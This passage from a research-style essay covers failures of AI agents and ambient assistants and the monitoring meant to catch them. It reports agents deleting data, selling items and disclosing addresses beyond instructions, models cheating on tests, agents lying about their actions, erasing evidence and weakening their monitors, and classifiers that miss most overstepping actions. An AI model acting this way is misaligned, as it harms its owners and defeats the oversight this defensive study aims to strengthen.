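The agent that erased PocketOS's database had a similar problem. It used an access token issued for managing internet domains, but the token could also be used to delete production data. In both cases the access was too broad from the start, so an expiry date would not have helped. An expiry date would help when circumstances change later, as when Microsoft Copilot kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories that their owners had since made private. Ideally, an agent fixing one bug should have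 its own account, with access only to the affected system and only until the bug is fixed.

### Whether the set-up matters more than the model

Wang and colleagues conclude from cases like these that how an agent fails depends more on its deployment configuration than on the model's competence. By configuration they mean how much the agent does between points of human involvement, whether a person is involved before the consequential step, and whether anyone can undo the result. The same model doing the same task can therefore fail differently under different configurations. They also argue that four common safeguards are each insufficient.

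All twelve failure modes occurred at both low and high autonomy, so lowering autonomy does not eliminate any of them. It changes their form, so that a person gets a wrong answer instead of a deleted file, which may be what the person wants. The study cannot show whether failures also become rarer, because it has no count of successful uses. The researchers also acknowledge that they derived the modes from mostly low-autonomy incidents, which made it less likely that the high-autonomy ones would need new categories.

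Approval steps fail if the agent skips them, if the one dangerous operation doesn't require approval, if the agent inherits somebody's authority, or if people approve by reflex, as research on permission prompts suggests they do. In one case, a request phrased as routine administration led a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records. The export required no approval, and the system logged it only after the data had left.

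Model safety tests miss many failures because they often use harmful instructions or hostile inputs, while many of the recorded incidents began when the agent misread an ordinary request. The tests also set the user's role in advance, so they cannot show whether the user would have had time to notice the mistake.

A good record can make people less careful. A Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months, and had posted videos praising it, died when the car drove under a lorry's trailer. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of that trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite 13 warnings. A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. After *n* days without a failure, a daily failure rate of up to about 3/*n* is still plausible, so even if the task stays the same, 100 such days are compatible with about one failure a month.

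Wang and colleagues object only to relying on one of these safeguards to cover everything. Their incidents can't show that configuration matters more than the model, because no two involve the same model and task in different set-ups. Two experiments with programming agents come closer to showing this. Both varied the model and the framework, which is the software that supplies the model's tools and determines when it stops to ask. They gave agents harmless requests and checked whether the agents did anything outside the request, such as copying passwords into a file.

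The first, *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in the OpenHands framework and 27.7% in Claude Code. The largest gap between models within one framework was smaller, at 15.9 percentage points. In 76 paired scenarios, one model in Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated what it was allowed to do, but did so in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that passage.

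The second experiment, from *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covered 20 combinations with 500 runs each. These are the shares of runs in which the agent overstepped.

| Framework | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GLM-5 | MiniMax-M2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 19.6% | 5.4% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 23.2% | 14.6% |
| Codex CLI | 11.2% | 6.4% | 25.8% | 23.0% | 14.0% | 16.1% |
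| Gemini CLI | 11.0% | 4.8% | 18.4% | 15.0% | 6.8% | 11.2% |
| OpenHands | 42.8% | 22.6% | 25.2% | 57.2% | 33.0% | 36.2% |

Qu and colleagues attribute 56% of the variation to the framework, 21% to the model and 23% to particular combinations of the two. This split seems to support the configuration argument, but it depends heavily on OpenHands. Without the OpenHands row, the framework accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the table's percentages and the model for about half.

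OpenHands had also been the most restrained framework in the first experiment. With Sonnet 4.6, its rate rose from 1.1% in the first experiment to 42.8% in the second, while Claude Code's fell from 27.7% to 19.6%. The second experiment counted any unrequested file the agent added or deleted, including some that a user might have accepted, and it focused on scenarios that had already caused problems. If OpenHands tends to leave extra files behind, the new scoring could explain much of its rise, but that is a guess. The figures are not rates for ordinary use, and the 56% is not a general estimate of how much frameworks matter.

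Other tests show that models behave very differently on the same tasks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan used 25 scenarios to measure how often models cheat to get a better score. The rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had done best in HALO-Arena at judging when and how far to help. In another test, CheatBench, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11% and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

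Cheating can also lead an agent to overstep, though it is different from misreading a request. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan says models often learn to cheat in training, when they are rewarded for passing a check without doing the task. Changing the configuration does not remove the habit, but Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes curb it.

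The configuration argument is therefore strongest as a claim about consequences. The model strongly affects how often an agent tries something it shouldn't, while the configuration largely determines what the attempt can damage and whether anyone can stop it. When an owner is choosing between two models, their error rates matter a great deal if the assistant can delete things permanently, and much less if it has the read-only access that would have protected Yue's inbox.

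### Why ambient assistants cannot be picked out

Incident reports rarely record whether an agent was running in the background, which is the study's most important gap for ambient assistants. Wang and colleagues considered coding this, along with approval requirements, persistence and the range of actions available, but the reports were too inconsistent. The 695 incidents therefore don't show how many involved a continuously running assistant that chose to act.

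The high-autonomy group is a poor substitute because it includes incidents that began with a command, such as those involving Kiro, the eggs that Operator bought and the folder of family photographs. The low-autonomy group includes an Alexa speaker in Portland that recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The couple learned of it only when he told them. The speaker was listening all day, and nobody had knowingly asked it to do anything. The products that have made ambient assistants common are also missing, because the researchers copied the repositories in June, before Meta released Muse in September.

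A few extra fields would fix much of this. Wang and colleagues want repositories to record the level of autonomy, how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, whether there was an approval step, whether anyone could undo the result, and who was harmed. For ambient assistants, it would also help to record whether a command, a timer, or the assistant's own choice started the action. Robb published enough to fill in most of these fields for his keyboard case, though only Meta could supply the exact number of actions.

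### Incidents in which agents knew they were overstepping

The research organisation METR keeps a smaller collection with a stricter standard, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR (2026) scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its limits, and for deception, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. Muse's keyboard sale would not qualify, because nothing suggests that Muse knew Robb would object.

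Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent's concealment could have fooled a user who looked more closely. These cases matter for ambient assistants because an owner who is not watching depends on the assistant's report. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. This offers limited reassurance, because an agent that had erased its traces would be unlikely to appear in the collection. METR also cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept private.

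The collection also depends on who publishes incidents. METR took 18 cases from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 instances of cheating, and companies shared two more anonymously. Of the 24 from public documents, 21 appeared in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, and three in an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have a large share only because it disclosed more.

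The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The experts would be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. An investigator could then repeat an incident, once with the same model and narrower permissions and once with a different model and the original permissions, to see which change prevented it.

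## Monitoring that can catch these failures early

Investigating an incident helps later users of the model, but someone whose assistant is emptying their inbox needs a warning within seconds. A monitor can check an action before it runs, watch it while it runs, or examine the record afterwards. Checking beforehand can prevent harm, but the least evidence is available then because nobody has yet complained about the action or undone it.

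### Ranking an action before it runs

A monitor that examined every action closely would be slow and expensive, so it needs a way to choose. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a September 2025 report with authors from universities, companies and civil society groups, proposes three criteria:

- Stakes are how serious a failure would be. Access to financial data and actions that affect somebody's health rank high, while scheduling and summarising rank low.
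- Reversibility is how easily someone can correct the result. The report counts payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible.
- Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do. An agent that chooses its own tools, combines them and remembers things between sessions needs closer monitoring than one with a fixed set of tools and no lasting memory.

Muse, Dots and OpenClaw all have extensive affordances, so the third criterion mostly shows that such products need monitoring at all. Stakes and reversibility can sort the actions within a product, but only if the monitor looks beyond the type of action. Sorted by type alone, all of Muse's replies about the keyboard would rank equally, including the one with Robb's address. Scheduling counts as low-stakes, yet Andrew's agent was only booking gym classes when it removed a stranger from a waitlist. (Partnership on AI offers its categories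 as illustrations, not as a complete list.)

Software could rank a household's actions better by looking at their content. It could check whether an outgoing message contains an address, a password or an account number, and whether an action spends money or commits somebody to be somewhere. It could also check whether the assistant can reverse the action. A monitor that required a tested way to undo each action would have held the gym cancellation, even though nobody had written a rule about waitlists.

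### Checking the permission that covers it

The next check is whether the owner has allowed the action. Tang and colleagues propose a permission ledger, which the software keeps separate from the model's guesses about what the owner wants. It would record the permitted actions, what they apply to, their purpose and when the permission expires. Only a verified event, such as the owner giving consent, changing the scope of that consent or withdrawing it, could alter the ledger.

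The ledger helps only if its entries are narrow. Here is Robb's permission as it seems to have worked, next to one that would have matched his expectations.

| Field | "Allow Always" | A narrower entry |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Send Marketplace messages | Answer questions about the item |
| Applies to | Any buyer | Buyers asking about the keyboard |
| Purpose | None recorded | Describing the item, not agreeing a sale |
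| Expiry | None | When the keyboard sells |

Accepting the offer fits the first entry but not the second. Software can easily find a street address in a message, but it cannot always tell a description from an agreement. "Sure, that works" could be either. For such messages, the monitor must either ask the owner or use another model to interpret the meaning.

Anthropic uses a model for this in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier replaces most approval prompts. The classifier is meant to catch actions like those in the company's internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository, and another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Neither agent had malicious instructions, but both took initiative that the user had not intended, as Muse did when it sold the keyboard.

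Less depends on such judgements when the assistant's access is limited. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, connected agents to Home Assistant, an open-source program for running a smart home. They gave each agent a restricted set of tools and a temporary access token that the owner could revoke at any moment. When they asked an agent for information from a part of the system it was not supposed to reach, it tried the tools it had and failed, without anything having to recognise the attempt as improper. The owner can also stop the agent by revoking the token instead of messaging it, but somebody still has to notice the problem first.

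### Watching the screen while the agent works

An action can become wrong after the agent chooses it but before the agent carries it out. Agents that operate a browser or desktop usually take a screenshot, reason about it for several seconds, act, and wait for a fixed time before looking again. If the page changes before the agent acts, the agent may click where its target used to be.

Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, added a small separate model, called NightWatch, that monitors the screen at ten frames a second. It never chooses what the agent does. It answers questions from a fixed list of 16, such as whether a dialog has appeared or the page is still loading, and ordinary software compares its answers with fixed thresholds. The software can then intervene in three ways:

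- It interrupts the agent's reasoning if a dialog, an error or a different page appears, and the agent starts again from the current screen.
- It checks the target just before the agent acts, and discards the action if the target has moved or something covers it.
- It waits after the action until the screen has settled, then wakes the agent, which replaces the fixed delay.

In a colour-matching game, for example, the agent chose a cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. The software discarded the click, which would have landed on orange.

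The watcher can't easily tell when a page has finished loading, because pages often stop moving for a moment while they load. Su and colleagues trained it on recordings, where they could look ahead and count a still frame as settled only if the screen stayed still afterwards.

The comparison of the watcher with the usual fixed delays covered 100 desktop tasks and 49 tasks on web pages that change by themselves, with each task run three times. These results are for the larger of the two agents.

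| Measure | Fixed delays | With the watcher |
|---|---|---|
| Success on desktop tasks | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| Time per desktop task outside the agent's reasoning | 197 seconds | 133 seconds |
| Total time per desktop task | 666 seconds | 615 seconds |
| Desktop steps that acted on an outdated screen | 17.4% | 8.3% |
| Success on changing web pages | 39.5% | 44.2% |

The watcher mostly saved time. On web pages, it added only seven successes in 147 runs, and the smaller agent did not improve there at all. When the researchers rebuilt the fixed delay inside their own software, it succeeded only 33.3% of the time, so two versions of the ordinary method differed by more than the watcher's gain. There is stronger evidence that the watcher prevents misplaced actions. Without its check before each action, the share of targeted actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%.

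This could stop an ambient assistant from paying if the price changes just before it presses "Buy". But the watcher checks timing, not whether the owner has permitted the action, so it would have let an agent empty Yue's inbox through a web page as long as the delete button stayed in place. Extending it to cover her case would be fairly simple, since software could also interrupt the agent and discard its next action when the owner sends a new message.

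### What Sentinel and the audit trail did not prevent

Muse had a monitor, Sentinel, when it sold the keyboard. According to Meta, Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as Muse but is isolated from it at the system level, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel checks whatever leaves the machine against existing authorisation policies. Owners can also limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios.

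A standing permission is such a policy. The message accepting the offer and the one with Robb's address would both have matched it, so Sentinel probably worked as designed. A monitor that enforces permissions cannot correct one that its owner has misunderstood. The match would also explain why Meta found no breach of its privacy controls.

The other failures may have escaped Sentinel for different reasons. Robb's minimum price was an instruction to Muse, and Sentinel could have enforced it only if Meta's software had also stored it as a policy. With Aten, the question was how text from his Mac had reached Muse. If the Mac app uploaded his messages, they were entering the virtual machine, and a check on what leaves it would not have caught them. Muse sent its false explanation to its own owner, who was entitled to receive its messages.

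Meta also promises owners a complete audit trail of everything Muse has done and plans to do. The planned actions are more useful here. Muse arranged the pickup before the buyer set off, so a complete trail should have listed it while Robb could still cancel. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether it did. Even if it did, Robb might not have seen the entry, because he had delegated the sale so that he wouldn't have to follow it. An audit trail gives early warning only if the software alerts the owner to the few entries that matter, such as a promise that the owner will be home at eight.

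The assistant also must not be able to alter the trail or the monitor, since OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them.

### Comparing the assistant's account with the log

A model's explanation of its own actions is unreliable, so the first step afterwards is to compare it with the action log. The best evidence on this comes from programming agents, whose commands are easy to record.

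*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes tests in which a planted file had the same name as legitimate software, so that an agent could run hidden code by accident. The hidden code ran in 62 trials. The agent mentioned a risk at some point in 46 of them, but only 13 final reports mentioned the security problem, and some of those falsely denied that the code had run. An owner who read only the final reports would have missed most of what the agents had noticed.

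Checking for the marker file left by the hidden code was not enough either, because some agents deleted or overwrote it. In another trial, the code never ran, but the agent happened to save its own report in the same place. The researchers could distinguish these cases only by matching each command with an independent record of file changes.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) identifies two common kinds of unsupported claim. In the first, an agent reports an outcome without having taken the action that would produce it. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log contained only file reads and text searches. In the second, an agent gives a number that nothing in the log supports, such as 39 modified files after a handful of edits. The agents may well have believed these claims.

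A household assistant's claims could be compared with its log in the same way. If it says "I've told the school," the log should contain a message to the school, and "I cancelled both bookings" should match two cancellations. This is easiest if the assistant has to attach a log entry to each claim. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites several systems that link claims to evidence like this. It also cites an analysis of 20,574 programming sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misaligned episodes (not of all sessions).

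Numbers are even easier to check. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes software that recalculates an agent's stated total from the results its tools returned. This check caught 60% of failed runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised that to 96%, with no false alarms in 63 correct runs. On 120 later runs, the first check caught 54% of failures and the two together caught 93%, again with no false alarms. The tasks were artificial and had clearly defined totals, so the checks would probably work less well on household tasks.

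Dubey also tested a way to repair failed runs. The software returned each run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and let it continue from there. Simply trying again recovered 16% of the runs, while telling the agent which check had failed recovered 45%. Supplying the recalculated figures as well did no better. This repair suits drafts and calculations, because it cannot recall a message the assistant has already sent.

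A recalculation cannot catch an error in the source, such as the false note about a nut allergy. The records needed for monitoring may also be missing. *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, from Partnership on AI, reports that frameworks for building agents do not consistently produce them. A claim with no log entry should therefore be investigated, but the missing entry does not prove the claim false.

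### Counting how often people undo things

Monitoring can use the evidence owners provide when they undo an action, refuse a suggestion or correct a mistake. One undo means little, because people change their minds. A lasting rise in undos, refusals or corrections suggests that something has gone wrong. Perhaps the assistant is relying on a false note, or a new model has worse judgment than the old one.

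The simplest alarm is a daily limit, but it ignores a problem that stays just below the limit for weeks. A cumulative-sum chart, which factories have used since the 1950s to detect small shifts in production, adds up the excess over several days. Let *k* be an allowance somewhat above the normal daily count. Starting from zero, the running total each day is

S = max(0, previous S + today's count − k).

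The total, S, falls on a quiet day but never below zero, so a good month does not offset a later bad week. The alarm goes off when S reaches a chosen level. Suppose k is 2, the alarm level is 4, and the owner undoes 1, 0, 3, 4, 3 and 5 actions on six successive days.

| Day | Undos | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 2 | 1 |
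| 4 | 4 | 1 + 4 − 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 + 3 − 2 | 4 (alarm) |
| 6 | 5 | 4 + 5 − 2 | 7 |

The chart triggers an alarm on day five, but a fixed limit of six undos a day never triggers one, even though the owner is undoing actions far more often than at the start.

A limit of six is rather lenient, so a fair comparison should include a stricter one. Suppose undos occur independently and normally average one a day. The table gives each rule's average time between false alarms, then its average time to detect a rise.

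| Rule | Time between false alarms | Delay after a rise to 2 a day | Delay after a rise to 3 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six or more in a day | 4.6 years | 60 days | 12 days |
| Five or more in a day | 9 months | 19 days | 5.4 days |
| Cumulative sum, k = 2, alarm at 4 | 18 months | 14 days | 4.4 days |

The cumulative sum gives half as many false alarms as the limit of five and still detects both rises sooner. Real undos often come in bursts, as when an owner reverses ten related calendar changes at once, so software should count a burst as one event. It should also adjust for how much the assistant does, because an owner who connects a second email account may undo twice as many actions even if the assistant is working just as well.

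The chart depends on people noticing mistakes and bothering to correct them. Luna's lenient replies about lateness would not have set off an alarm, because nobody undid them. An owner who has given up on the assistant may also stop correcting it, so a sudden fall in undos doesn't always mean the assistant has improved. If the assistant has been bad from the first day, its poor performance becomes the chart's baseline.

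Dubey applied the same formula to the agent's behaviour, so the method doesn't depend on anyone noticing a mistake. A small program learned from successful runs to predict features of the agent's next step, such as which tool it would use and how similar its output would be to earlier output. Each step was scored on how far it departed from the prediction, and this score replaced the undo count. The method suits failures that develop over several steps, because each step may look only slightly unusual. It still missed very slow changes of goal, in which every step closely resembled the one before.

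### The earliest sign of each failure

The five failures become visible at different times, and some of them too late.

| Failure | Earliest visible sign | Can it appear before harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Acting beyond instructions | A proposed action, or the data in it, that no permission clearly covers | Yes |
| Opaque action | A log entry that the assistant's account omits or contradicts | Usually not |
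| Premature conclusion | A proposed action whose stated reason has no support in the source it cites | Sometimes |
| Error accumulation | A stored note without a source, then a rise in corrections | Yes, before most of it |
| Irreversible effect | A request to delete, pay or disclose | Only as a warning about the type of action |

An opaque action usually gives no warning before it does harm, because no one can find the assistant's account false until the assistant has given it. When Muse suggested a column to Aten, it had already obtained the conversation. Logging each source the assistant opens could reveal the reading, but only if the owner received the log entry immediately, and even then the assistant might already have read a great deal.

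An irreversible effect gives no early sign that it is a mistake. A request to delete a folder shows that the result may be permanent, but a mistaken deletion looks the same as a correct one. Safeguards therefore have to depend on the type of action, with approval or staging for every deletion, because evidence of a mistake appears only after the files are gone.

Monitoring can catch a premature conclusion early only if the assistant has to give its evidence. For example, before Ana's assistant cancels the groceries because it thinks she is going on holiday, it could be required to produce the email that confirms the trip. It would find a price quote but no booking. An assistant that relies on a camera may have no other evidence to check, and brake lights can look like a fire until the next image arrives.

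### How often monitors are wrong

The classifier in Claude Code is a useful example because both Anthropic and outsiders have tested it. According to Anthropic's figures, as relayed by Backslash Security, it blocks 0.4% of legitimate actions and misses 17% of the real cases in which an agent did more than the user intended. For an assistant that takes 40 actions a day, 0.4% would mean one needless stop about every six days. If the assistant overstepped once a month, the classifier would miss one case about every six months.

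An outside stress test of 253 actions, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, gave much worse results. The classifier missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 it should have allowed (19.8%). At that 19.8% rate, the same assistant would stop needlessly eight times a day.

The tests differ because the outside researchers deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, so their figures are not estimates for ordinary programming. But households contain many pairs like these, such as two contacts called Sarah, or one door code for the cleaner and another for the family. An assistant that often has to choose between near-identical targets will probably get less protection than Anthropic's figure suggests.

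Monitors based on normal behaviour can fail when the model they watch is replaced. Dubey's monitor worked well on the model whose successful runs it was trained on. When Dubey moved it to another model doing the same tasks, it could no longer distinguish good runs from bad and raised false alarms on 75% of the good ones. Retraining it on the new model restored most of its accuracy. A company that replaces the model in its assistant therefore needs to retrain the monitor too, or owners may get many false alarms right after the switch.

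Reading a home's device logs is even harder. The models that Zou and colleagues tested missed many anomalies and raised many false alarms. Even when they correctly detected an anomaly, they explained it poorly. An automatic judge scored the explanations from 1 to 5, counting 4 or more as valid. Only two models gave valid explanations more than 70% of the time for snapshots of a home, and the best average score for sequences of events was 3.19.

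Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested whether models could respond to failures such as a power cut, an offline device or two sensors that disagreed. They compared the models' answers with reference answers for 25 cases. Across six models and four ways of running them, F1 scores ranged from 33% to 49%, with margins of error mostly between 7 and 10 points. The test is too small to rank the models, but all of them were too unreliable to repair a home unsupervised.

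In both studies, models had to infer what was wrong from the state of the home. They have much less to infer when a log records who or what made each change.

### Cost, surveillance and too many alerts

Partnership on AI warns that monitoring an agent may cost about as much as running it. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, note that storing every model call, reasoning step and tool result soon becomes impractical for a large organisation. They recommend matching the level of monitoring to the risk. Anthropic cut the extra computation needed for another set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the first flagged.

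Most of the checks a household needs take little computation. Counting undos takes almost none, and Dubey's behaviour monitor takes less than a thousandth of a second per step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* states that its classifier uses a small number of extra tokens per action, and that the company no longer charges most subscribers for them. Removing repetitive log entries can also reduce processing. In a test with 50 long device histories, Zou and colleagues used this method to cut the text the models had to process by more than half, with little effect on accuracy. The screen watcher needs more computing power, since Su and colleagues ran it on a data-centre graphics processor.

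The objection about surveillance is harder to answer. A log that can show whether the assistant turned off the heating can also show who came home at two in the morning. It covers partners, children and guests, who may never have agreed to the assistant, let alone to being recorded. Whoever controls the account can read the log, and perhaps the company can too. Meta plans a version of Muse in which only the owner holds the encryption key, so Meta can't see inside the virtual machine. That would protect the owner's privacy from Meta, but the owner could still read records of everyone else in the household. Meta would also find it harder to investigate a complaint like Robb's unless the owner shared the records.

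Recording less helps protect privacy. An entry can show that a message contained the home address without storing the message, and the undo chart needs only one number a day. Srikumar and Nguyen want the industry to decide, before a common format becomes established, what agents log, who may read it and how long companies keep it. A household could reasonably keep detailed entries for a month and only records of payments, deletions and disclosures for longer. However, if an error develops slowly, the entry that shows where it began may be deleted before anyone looks for it.

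More monitoring also means more alerts, and most alerts about rare events are false. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day and 71% report burnout. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) divides human oversight of agents into auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering, all of which take a person's time. An owner who bought an assistant to save an hour a week will not spend it reading the assistant's log. It is better for the software to handle most alarms without the owner. It can hold a doubtful message, repeat a failed calculation, or put a rise in undos into a weekly summary, and interrupt the owner only when something is about to become permanent.

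### Monitors that share the model's blind spots

A second monitor adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each of two monitors misses 17% of bad actions. Only about 3% get past both if their errors are independent, but the full 17% do if the monitors are copies of one model and miss the same actions. Seymour's supervision of Claudius had this problem, since both ran on the same model.

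Dubey's results show how much a different kind of monitor can add. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught about 55% of failures overall and wrongly flagged about 5% of good runs. It caught all 21 cases in which an agent had changed its goal, but only 18% of those in which corrupted information had entered the agent's context. The behaviour monitor caught every case of corrupted information on the same set of runs. It did much worse on some other sets, particularly when an agent received the wrong document, so the two monitors would not always complement each other this well. Using both also combines their false alarms.

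Ordinary software shares the fewest blind spots with a model. A program that subtracts two numbers or looks for a street address can fail, but not because a buyer's story was persuasive. But somebody has to know in advance what the program should look for.

Some people would therefore rather restrict agents than monitor them. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions work only against failures somebody has predicted, while monitoring can reveal failures nobody predicted. This is a good argument for monitoring slow failures, such as false notes that spread or a growing number of corrections, where a warning in the first week prevents most of the damage. The argument is much weaker for sudden failures, such as a deleted database or a disclosed address. An alarm would have come too late for PocketOS, whose database and backups disappeared within seconds.
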